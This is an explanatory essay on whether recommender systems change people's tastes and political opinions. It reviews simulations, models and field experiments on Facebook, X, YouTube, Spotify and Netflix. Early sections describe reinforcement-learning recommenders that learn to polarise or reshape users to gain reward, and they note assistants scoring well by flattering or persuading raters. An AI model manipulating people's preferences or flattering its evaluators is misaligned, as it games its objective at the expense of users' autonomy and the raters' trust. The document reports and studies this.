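A recommender that maximises the next click shows Ines whatever she is most likely to play now. One that plans ahead maximises the total plays it predicts over many evenings, so it may show her something she is less likely to play tonight if that should lead to more plays later. Companies increasingly train recommenders to plan this way using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices to raise its total reward over time.

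*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this makes him like them, and it gains 100 points each time after that. Its total is back to zero after two showings and reaches 800 after ten. A system that counts only the next response would not show Bob any conspiracy theories, while one that plans three or more steps ahead would show them to him and change what he likes.

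Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found that a program could learn such a strategy by itself. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever the program showed her a right-wing article, she became more likely to click on left-wing ones. The program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of its recommendations finding out which side a user was on. It then showed her mostly articles from the opposite side, which she rarely clicked on, and spent the second half collecting clicks from the now more partisan user. It didn't do this to centrists, whom it couldn't polarise.

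A recommender that plans only a short way ahead can still do harm. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the service less later, and a system that optimizes only for the next click isn't penalized for that loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. Such a system can also change people's tastes as a side effect, even though its objective doesn't reward changing them.

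### Estimate, compare, penalise

Micah Carroll and other researchers proposed a way to check a recommender before its release, first in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021). Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed it further. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what people saw and what they chose, and use it to estimate how their tastes would move under a new recommender.
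2. Compare that movement with a baseline that seems safe.
3. Train the recommender again with a penalty for moving people away from the baseline.

The study scored each item a person chose by three sets of tastes: the ones she had at that moment, the ones she started with, and the ones she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The last two served as baselines. If Ines ends up loving thrillers, for example, a thriller scores well by her current tastes but may score badly by the ones she started with.

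The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose tastes they could look up:

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but it changed people so much that their earlier selves would have got nothing out of the items it recommended. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

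The researchers made simulated users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so that changing users would benefit the recommender. The simulation therefore doesn't show that real recommenders behave this way. Using the method with real people also requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, because a log contains only the choices.

### Compared with what?

Choosing the baseline is harder than computing the penalty. If the baseline is Ines's tastes at the start, the penalty counts every taste she later acquires as damage. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that served his starting preferences would encourage those ways of thinking.

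Using a random feed as the baseline allows for some change, because people's tastes also change without a recommender. The 2022 paper uses it to approximate an ideal that nobody can observe, in which a person can look through the whole catalogue and fully control how her tastes develop. But a random feed influences people too. If two-thirds of the catalogue is thrillers, about two-thirds of what the feed shows will be thrillers. Even a perfect estimate of how someone would have developed without the system would be a poor standard for a tutor or a therapist, whose purpose is to improve on that development.

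Judging the system by the person's final preferences is worse, because it lets the system produce whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of AI assistants comes close to this. Human raters compare answers after reading them, so an assistant can score well by being right, but also by flattering or persuading the raters.

They compared eight standards and found faults in every one. The most cautious standard allows the system to influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after the influence, would prefer the result to having no system at all. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard, because the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories would object to any other policy.

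Bob's example also shows why mathematics can't determine whether the influence is harmful. If the numbers were the same but Bob came to love something worthwhile, the influence could look like a benefit. Telling the cases apart requires judging how his taste changed and whether the new taste is a good one. Historical theories of autonomy and the debate about adaptive preferences already dealt with these questions.

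### A model of drifting taste

Tastes might drift even if the recommender never plans ahead. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies a model in which people grow to like what they are shown more, provided they already liked it somewhat.

The model represents Ines's tastes by a list of numbers, p, and each item by a similar list, q. Suppose the first number is for thrillers and the second for documentaries. Both lists have length one, meaning that the squares of their numbers add up to one. Her affinity for an item is p·q, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. After she watches the item, her tastes change in two steps:

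1. Add η(p·q)q to p, where η (the Greek letter eta) sets how easily she is influenced.
2. Rescale the result to length one.

The more she likes the item, the further she moves towards it. If p·q is negative, she dislikes it and moves away.

Suppose her tastes are p = (0.8, 0.6), a slight preference for thrillers, and the service shows her a pure thriller, q = (1, 0), with η = 0.5. Her affinity for it is 0.80. The first step adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to her thriller number, giving (1.2, 0.6). Dividing by the length of that list, 1.34, gives about (0.89, 0.45), so her affinity is now 0.89. After another thriller, her tastes are about (0.95, 0.32) and her affinity is 0.95.

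Each thriller multiplies the ratio between her two numbers by 1.5. It starts at 4 to 3, reaches 3 to 1 after two films, and would be about 77 to 1 after ten. She would then have almost no taste for documentaries left, although she liked everything she watched.

In this model, the service can please someone like Ines just by finding one item she likes a little and showing it repeatedly. Even the film closest to her tastes shifts them towards it, unless it already matches them exactly. Dean and Morgenstern call the result "mode collapse", because people who started with slightly different tastes all end up at the nearest available item. It would take viewing data to show whether real audiences narrow like this.

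Random recommendations can prevent the drift if their pulls balance. Suppose the service also has a documentary with a little suspense, q = (0.28, 0.96). Ines's affinity for it is also 0.8, but it lies on the other side of her tastes from the thriller. If the service tosses a coin to choose between them, it adds an average of (0.256, 0.192) to her tastes. This is 0.32 times her existing tastes, (0.8, 0.6), so it points in the same direction, and after rescaling she is, on average, where she started.

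Each film still shifts her tastes a little. To show that they settle, Dean and Morgenstern have to assume that she becomes harder to influence over time. The service also needs suitable items on both sides of her tastes. It has to learn those tastes too, but every film it shows her for that purpose may change them. Not every random feed would work. In an earlier model with the same kind of drift, showing everyone the same randomly chosen content eventually split the population into two opposite camps.

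All of this follows from the update rule, which is an assumption. Nobody measured an η of 0.5, and if η is zero, Ines can watch thrillers for ten years without her tastes changing. Real people also get bored, which has the opposite effect. The model shows how tastes could drift if exposure increased liking, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### The sleep reminder that kept people up

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how much a small change to a feed can do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that the platform ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed.

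The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. In the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boosted reminders, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder, since only about 18% of the boosted group and 2% of the others saw one. The researchers estimate that seeing a reminder because of the boost raised a person's late-night use by 93%, a surprisingly large effect for one boosted video in a feed of about 400 a day.

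The researchers estimated that late-night use was up 13.8% in the campaign week and still up 3.6% eight weeks later. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender. On their account, the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked. Because those people rarely saw any, they rarely responded to it, so the recommender kept showing them little. When they watched the reminders, the recommender learned that they liked celebrities and related entertainment, and it continued to show them this content after the boost had ended.

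The feeds changed in a way that fits this explanation. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9% and the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. The types of video that gained most tended to be ones that celebrity fans had already been seeing often. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, stayed the same, so people probably hadn't just grown fonder of the platform.

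Luo and colleagues also expected the largest change in celebrity recommendations among people who had been getting a moderate amount, because the recommender had the most to learn about them. The estimates went in that direction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign raised use, but the reason is less certain. A recommender responds to people's behaviour, so the feeds could have changed because it detected tastes people already had or because they had acquired new ones. People also became more likely to play what it recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices of video within each category, but say they can't fully rule out that people became more willing to watch in general. Some users may also have got used to going to bed later, which would help explain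 why the effect lasted longest at night.

If Luo and colleagues are right, the experiment is evidence that the recommender got better at matching users' tastes, not that it changed them. This may still be bad for users' autonomy, because the recommender learned what would keep them watching at three in the morning, when some of them may have wanted to be asleep.

### Does changing people pay?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell went much further in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make people more extreme. Zach Freitas-Groff replied in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences* (2021) that this could happen in principle but probably wasn't happening yet. He argued that changing people is hard, and that any gain from it would be difficult to detect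 amid noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. He also distinguished changing people's preferences from telling them about something new. Someone who discovers a channel about glaciers and watches all of it may have wanted something like it all along.

The argument about noise is weaker for a very large platform. Luo and colleagues could clearly detect a 2% change in total use with 200,000 people, and the platform has over 400 million users a day. But tracing a click in October to a recommendation in March is harder, and a system would have to do that to benefit from slowly changing someone.

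The point about existing tastes is stronger, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation partly supports it. They compared their program, which learned to polarise users, with a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the time and then always recommended the source that had got the most clicks. The rule earned about as much reward, so polarising users brought little extra benefit, even in a simulation designed to make it possible. But the program learned to polarise users every time the researchers retrained it, so training can settle on a strategy that isn't much better than the alternatives.

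In reply to Freitas-Groff, one commenter suggested asking whether training would produce the same feed if extreme content did not make people more predictable, and guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the exploitation of users similarly. A recommender exploits its influence if it would have learned to recommend something else in a world where recommendations couldn't affect people's preferences. Researchers can create that world in a simulation, but not on a live platform.

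Even a clear answer would cover only what the recommender gains. If Dean and Morgenstern's model is roughly right, Ines's tastes will drift whether or not her service profits.

### Telling a new taste from a better match

Ordinary viewing records can't show whether a viewer's tastes have changed, because what she plays depends on both her tastes and what the service shows her. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (2023) used public data from more than 50,000 Amazon customers to estimate how much effort it would take them to get different book recommendations, and found that this effort had increased over time. But the method selected an unrepresentative group of customers, and recommendations can become harder to change without readers' tastes becoming fixed.

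Researchers therefore need to vary at random what people see. Netflix did this in a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025). Each group saw more of one kind of title, such as unscripted shows, and less of the rest. Such an experiment can show how recommendations affect viewing, but if people watch more of what they are shown, that doesn't prove their tastes have changed, since people mostly choose from what they notice.

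The informative measurements would come after the boost ended:

| After the boost | If the service only found existing tastes | If tastes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Show everyone the same menu, with the same descriptions | Both groups choose alike | The boosted group chooses more of the boosted kind |
| Stop the recommender from learning anything from the boost | The extra viewing ends | Some of it continues |
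| Compare with ratings people gave beforehand | The effect is mostly in people who already liked such titles | It also appears in people who didn't |

The platform could have run the second of these tests during the sleep-reminder campaign by keeping the responses of half the boosted users out of the recommender's training. Retraining could not then have caused any lasting effect in that half. A new habit still could have, so researchers would also have had to ask people what they liked and whether they were glad to be watching.

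None of these tests is perfect. The boosted group will have learned things about the titles that no description conveys, and a taste that takes two years to form won't show up after five weeks. Political opinions are easier to study because surveys can measure them separately from what people click on, as researchers have done with users of the social network X.

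## Do social media feeds change political opinions?

Researchers who survey people about politics usually measure three things. Partisanship is which party someone supports. Issue opinions are their views on matters such as immigration or a war. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45. A feed might change one of these three without changing the others.

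### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For several years the best evidence suggested that ranking made little difference. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users either to keep the normal ranked feed or to see the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months during the 2020 US election campaign.

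Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports how the chronological feed changed what people saw on Facebook. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what they saw, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed cut use by about a fifth.

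None of this had a detectable effect on users' polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Related experiments on Facebook removed reshared posts or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and they didn't detectably reduce polarisation either.

The chronological feed experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so it probably didn't miss a large average effect. But three months may be too short for opinions to change, and participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the study, so the ranked feed in the comparison differed somewhat from the usual one. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

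### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Critics of YouTube worried that its recommendations radicalise viewers by leading them to increasingly extreme videos. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

In the first three, each participant saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the other side. For the rest, three took the same side and one took the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

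The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points, and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. But people choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because they were offered different videos, so this isn't evidence that viewers' preferences changed.

Opinions hardly moved. The researchers scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most of the differences were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations shifted conservatives 0.03 points in the conservative direction, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 points. The choice of opening video had a somewhat clearer effect on moderates, which suggests that the surveys could detect persuasion when it happened.

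In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a sequence about the minimum wage that grew more extreme, and others watched one that stayed at the same level. The increase had no detectable effect on their opinions, although almost 90% of participants said they had learned something.

These results make it unlikely that one evening of YouTube radicalises ordinary viewers. They are much weaker evidence about years of use, particularly because the recommendations didn't depend on anyone's viewing history. Liu and colleagues also couldn't rule out large effects on a small, susceptible group.

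### Switching the ranking on

The Facebook and Instagram experiment tested only what happens when people lose a ranked feed they already have. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people get one. They didn't need the company's help because X lets users choose between "For you", a ranked feed that includes posts from accounts they don't follow, and "Following", a chronological feed.

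In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active US users of X through the polling company YouGov and asked whether they were using the ranked feed, which was X's default, or the chronological one. They then randomly told each person to use one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and paid $2.50 to those who returned for the final survey. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 were using the ranked feed when recruited and 1,206 the chronological one.

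The table compares people who switched feeds with people who began on the same feed and stayed there. The differences are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to Republican-leaning issues, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9, not significant |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0, not significant |
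| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8, not significant |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2, not significant |

For example, about 20% of the people who stayed on the chronological feed rejected the Trump investigations, compared with 25% of those who switched to the ranked one. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching to the ranked feed moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching in either direction didn't change partisanship or affective polarisation.

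The change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views stayed much the same. But the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

### Why switching it off might not undo the change

The ranked feed's political balance differed only slightly from the chronological feed's. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. Both feeds contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, as expected in a study with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The sources differed more, with posts from news organisations falling from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one, and posts from political activists rising from 21.5% to 27.3%.

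Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because people began to follow accounts that the ranked feed had shown them. Among the participants who shared their account names, those who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off mostly kept following the same accounts.

Following a few new accounts can change a feed considerably. Suppose Ines follows 40 accounts that each post twice a day, and reads them in chronological order. She tries the ranked feed, which shows her two activists she has never heard of, and she follows both. Each posts ten times a day. When she returns to the chronological feed, 20 of its 100 daily posts come from the activists, even though no algorithm is selecting posts.

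By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher among those who had switched the ranking on than among those who had never switched.

This could also explain the result on Facebook and Instagram. The ranking there had probably already influenced which pages and groups people followed, and they still followed them after the ranking was removed. If so, the 2020 experiment shows that ranking has little further effect on people who are used to it, but doesn't show how it affected them when it was first introduced.

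The raw figures on X fit this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the ranking on looked much like people who had been using it all along:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% |

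The comparison with the last column isn't randomised, though. People who had chosen the chronological feed were a little older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and still found that switching the algorithm on mattered more than switching it off. They couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as "autonomy or desire for control", which might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it.

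The experiment also doesn't establish that the new accounts caused the new opinions. Random assignment shows that the ranked feed changed both, but people may have changed their minds first and then looked for accounts that agreed with them. A further experiment could test this by giving some people a ranked feed that includes only accounts they already follow.

### How solid is the X result?

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The p-values for the priorities and the Trump investigations are 0.023 and 0.022, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. If the ranked feed had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one on Trump about once in 45 experiments, and the researchers asked about many things, which makes a chance finding more likely. The combined measure of policy and news opinions is stronger evidence because its p-value is 0.004 and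 it doesn't depend on picking out particular questions.

The contrast between switching on and switching off is less certain than it looks in the table. For the Trump investigations, the published p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +1.6 points for the effect of switching off, so a full reversal of the 5.5-point increase from switching on is unlikely, but a reversal of half of it is still possible.

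All the significant changes in opinion occurred among the 1,206 people who had opted out of ranking before the study, 24% of the sample. Most X users never opt out, and the ranked feed may have affected them differently when they first joined.

Imperfect compliance is a smaller problem. About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and among those who installed the browser extension, 89% were on the right feed. People who ignored their instructions would usually make an effect look smaller. Those who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out, but the researchers checked and concluded that this didn't explain the results.

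The shift toward conservative views may be specific to X in 2023. Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months by then, but an earlier study found that its ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi calls the tilt a by-product of ranking for engagement. He says the most engaging political posts at the time happened to be more conservative, and in another country they might not be. If he is right, a feed can change political opinions without its owner intending it or its software having learned to plan ahead.

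### Moving hostile posts down, and up

X's own ranking changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one. They used a browser extension to reorder people's ranked X feeds in the summer before the 2024 US election, and the study appeared in *Science* in 2025.

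A language model checked every political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile. Before the intervention, they made up about 11% of what participants saw.

After three days of normal use, the researchers changed some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, they added hostile posts, and the treated group saw 23% more of them than the control group.

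People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the study 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that this is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party have changed in three years. While scrolling, people also reported less anger and sadness when the feed had fewer hostile posts, and more when it had extra ones, but these emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

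The two experiments support each other because the effects are similar in size and opposite in direction. Each effect is only just statistically significant on its own, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.036. The final survey took place the day after the study ended, so it can't show how long the change in warmth lasted.

A larger follow-up, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this sort of effect lasts over months and occurs on other platforms. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. The study ran for six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also moved insults and outrage down. Two replaced some political posts with ones that might appeal to both sides or challenge stereotypes,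 and the last added news from a range of credible sources.

On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between the parties on the thermometer by 1.5 degrees. Only two had a significant effect individually: adding news, and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones. The second is the closest to what Piccardi and colleagues did, so it gives their result some support, though it isn't an exact replication. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

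The thermometer figures from the two studies are not quite comparable. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Part of that change came from people cooling towards their own party.

The effect was also slightly smaller than the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment could reliably detect, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Ranking can probably change how people feel about the other party, but for most people the change is small. It may be larger if a platform changes everyone's feed, since people would then write different posts as well as read different ones. The extension also worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

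### When is a changed opinion a loss of autonomy?

A feed's effect on autonomy depends less on whether people's opinions changed than on whether they could see the influence, chose it and could reverse it. The experiment on X doesn't show by itself that anyone became less autonomous, since people also change their minds about immigration after talking to a neighbour. The null result on Facebook and Instagram doesn't rule out a loss of autonomy either, because the ranked feed kept people on the platforms for longer and some of them may have wished it hadn't.

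X labels its two feeds, but the difference in their political tilt is hard to notice. Someone scrolling through one feed can't tell whether 15 or 17 of every hundred posts are conservative, and few people compare the two. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any impact on their experience, even though they had installed the extension themselves. Some of the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

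It is harder to say whether people chose the influence. Most users in Gauthier and colleagues' study were already on the ranked feed, but it is the default, so some may never have considered the alternative. Following an activist is a clearer choice, because Ines has to press a button and can see the account in her list afterwards. But she picks from the people the ranking shows her, and it doesn't select them for the quality of their arguments. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study that compared the feeds of 715 Americans with their stated values. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said that X's ranking optimises for engagement. If so, people who use the ranked feed have chosen to let X select posts for them, but they haven't necessarily chosen engagement as the standard.

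The same question arises when the influence seems benign. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study agreed to take part, but a platform that demoted hostile posts for everyone could change how millions of people feel about their opponents without most of them noticing. Users might also enjoy the platform less, since the alternative feeds made people's experience of social media slightly worse on average, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Warmer feelings between parties may justify a slightly worse experience, but Pettit would object to a company that could make that decision for its users and reverse it whenever it liked.

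Users can easily undo part of the influence by changing the feed setting or unfollowing accounts. Opinions didn't revert when people switched the ranking off, but that is not necessarily sinister, since people also keep views they form after hearing a good argument. It is more worrying if a new view lasts only because the same accounts keep repeating it.

An experiment could tell these cases apart. After participants had used the ranked feed for some months, researchers could show a random half of them which accounts they had found through it, and let them unfollow any or all of those accounts in one step. The researchers would later survey both halves about their opinions. If people unfollowed the accounts and their opinions drifted back, those opinions had depended on continuing to see posts that they didn't want once they knew the source. If they looked through the list, kept the accounts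 and stood by their views, a critic would need another reason to say the views weren't their own.

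## Does personalised selection narrow taste and culture?

A feed that doesn't change people's politics may still affect the range of things they watch, read and write. Some critics expect algorithms to give everyone the same taste, while others expect them to confine each person to a narrow taste of their own. Evidence for one prediction can be evidence against the other.

Suppose Ines and Tom each watch ten films in a month. They choose first from a list of the most popular titles, and then from lists fitted to each of them:

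| | Ines | Tom | Variety within each person | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same popular list | 5 documentaries, 5 thrillers | 5 documentaries, 5 thrillers | High | None |
| Personalised lists | 9 documentaries, 1 thriller | 1 documentary, 9 thrillers | Low | Large |

Personalisation narrows each person's choice of films and makes the two less alike. Researchers often measure variety by Shannon entropy, which is highest when a person's choices are spread evenly over the categories and zero when they all fall into one. With two categories, Ines's entropy drops from 1 to about 0.47. She would also now have to swap eight of her ten films to match Tom's month. Neither change would appear in the service's totals, because the two of them together watch ten documentaries and ten thrillers either way.

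The reverse can also happen. If Ines had only watched documentaries and Tom only thrillers, a shared list of hits would add variety to what each of them watches while making their viewing more alike.

### Podcasts and films

The pattern in the table comes from a 2019 experiment on Spotify, which Holtz, Carterette and colleagues describe in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. They studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks, Spotify showed each of them ten podcasts to try. One group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country, and the other saw podcasts that a program had picked based on the music they listened to.

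The personalised suggestions raised the number of podcast plays by 29%. Among people who listened to any podcasts, the variety of categories was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions, and listeners differed from each other 6% more. Personalisation had also drawn in new listeners, so the two groups being compared were partly made up of different kinds of people. But the researchers estimated almost the same drop in variety, 11.3%, for people who would have listened with or without personalisation.

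Many participants played only one or two podcasts, which leaves little room for variety. Podcasts with fewer category labels may also explain some of the drop. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared, so the suggestions probably changed what people played without much changing what they liked.

Recommendations can also widen people's choices by telling them about things they wouldn't have considered. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers took the 750 films the site rated most suitable and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group, the researchers only asked users about films in the second, and they left the third alone. Over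 six months, users watched about 3% of the films in the first group, about 1.4% of those in the second, and 1.2% of those in the third.

The recommendations also made people more certain about films they knew little about, and moved their expectations towards the site's predictions. This supports the defenders of personal guidance, because a film Ines has never heard of isn't much of an option for her. But the information is only as accurate as the site's predictions, and a commercial service may recommend a film for reasons other than how much she would like it.

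### Better recommendations on Netflix

About 80% of viewing on Netflix comes from recommendations. Besides its eight-group experiment, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* uses a statistical model to estimate what subscribers would watch under other recommendation systems. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of data from about two million Americans, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from.

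They measured concentration by adding up the squares of all the titles' shares of viewing. If four titles each get a quarter of the viewing, the result is 0.25. If one gets 70% and the others 10% each, it is 0.52. Engagement is the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. The table gives *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*' estimates of what would happen if Netflix replaced its current system:

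| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| An older personalised method | −4% | +37.5% |

According to the model, random recommendations would greatly reduce viewing and spread the rest only slightly more widely, presumably because people would still search for the titles they wanted. The older method, a simple version of what Netflix used around 2015, is also personalised, but it would concentrate viewing almost as much as a list of hits. So whether personalisation favours hits depends a good deal on the algorithm.

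*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested the same idea directly. Netflix froze its recommender for some of 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025, while the others received every update. None of the updates was designed to favour more or less popular titles.

With the updates, concentration fell by 5.7% in what Netflix recommended and by 1.2% in what people played. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and the least popular half hardly gained. Aridor and colleagues think that a weak algorithm recommends hits when it has too little data to predict who would like a less famous title. A better algorithm needs less data, but the most obscure titles still don't have enough.

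The average subscriber also played 1.2% more distinct titles, or about a quarter of a title more for someone who plays 20 in that time. This doesn't show that people watched more kinds of thing, since twelve thrillers count as twelve distinct titles.

Both Netflix studies are limited as evidence about Ines, mainly because they measure how viewing is spread over the whole catalogue. That spread could become more even while each subscriber's taste narrows, as happened on Spotify. The experiment also compares a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it doesn't show what people would watch without any recommender.

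Netflix employed everyone who wrote up the experiment and all the researchers behind the model except one, who was its paid contractor. The experiment's result is still hard to dismiss on those grounds because it used random assignment. Accepting the model's results takes more trust, although its predictions of how viewers switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what happened in the eight-group experiment. The model also infers people's tastes from viewing histories that earlier recommendations had already influenced. Its creators make no precise claims about whether subscribers are better off.

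### When an agent does the choosing

A recommender leaves the final choice to the viewer, while an AI agent can make that choice as well. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, which they revised in 2026, tested what this does to both kinds of narrowing. ("Basic" is slang for having conventional tastes.)

Their first study used old data from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, the researchers drew 50 pairs of pages the user already followed and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick one page from each pair. GPT-4o did this as two different agents. The generic agent had no information about the user, while the personalised agent had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a profile GPT-4o had written from their status updates.

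The researchers counted a page as distinctive if few people in the data followed it. Eminem had 12,353 followers, for example, and Edith Piaf had 69. Both agents favoured popular pages, which made users' choices less distinctive, by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and 0.08 with the personalised one. But the personalised agent reduced the variety of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent.

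The study's human baseline is weak because nobody had asked the users to choose between the two pages in a pair. The researchers used a random pick to represent their preferences. If a pair consists of Eminem and Edith Piaf, a random pick lands on Piaf half the time, but the user might choose Eminem nearly every time. An agent that also chose Eminem would be copying her accurately, yet it would still count as making her less distinctive. The study shows that agents would favour popular pages when cutting down a person's list, but not that she would have chosen differently.

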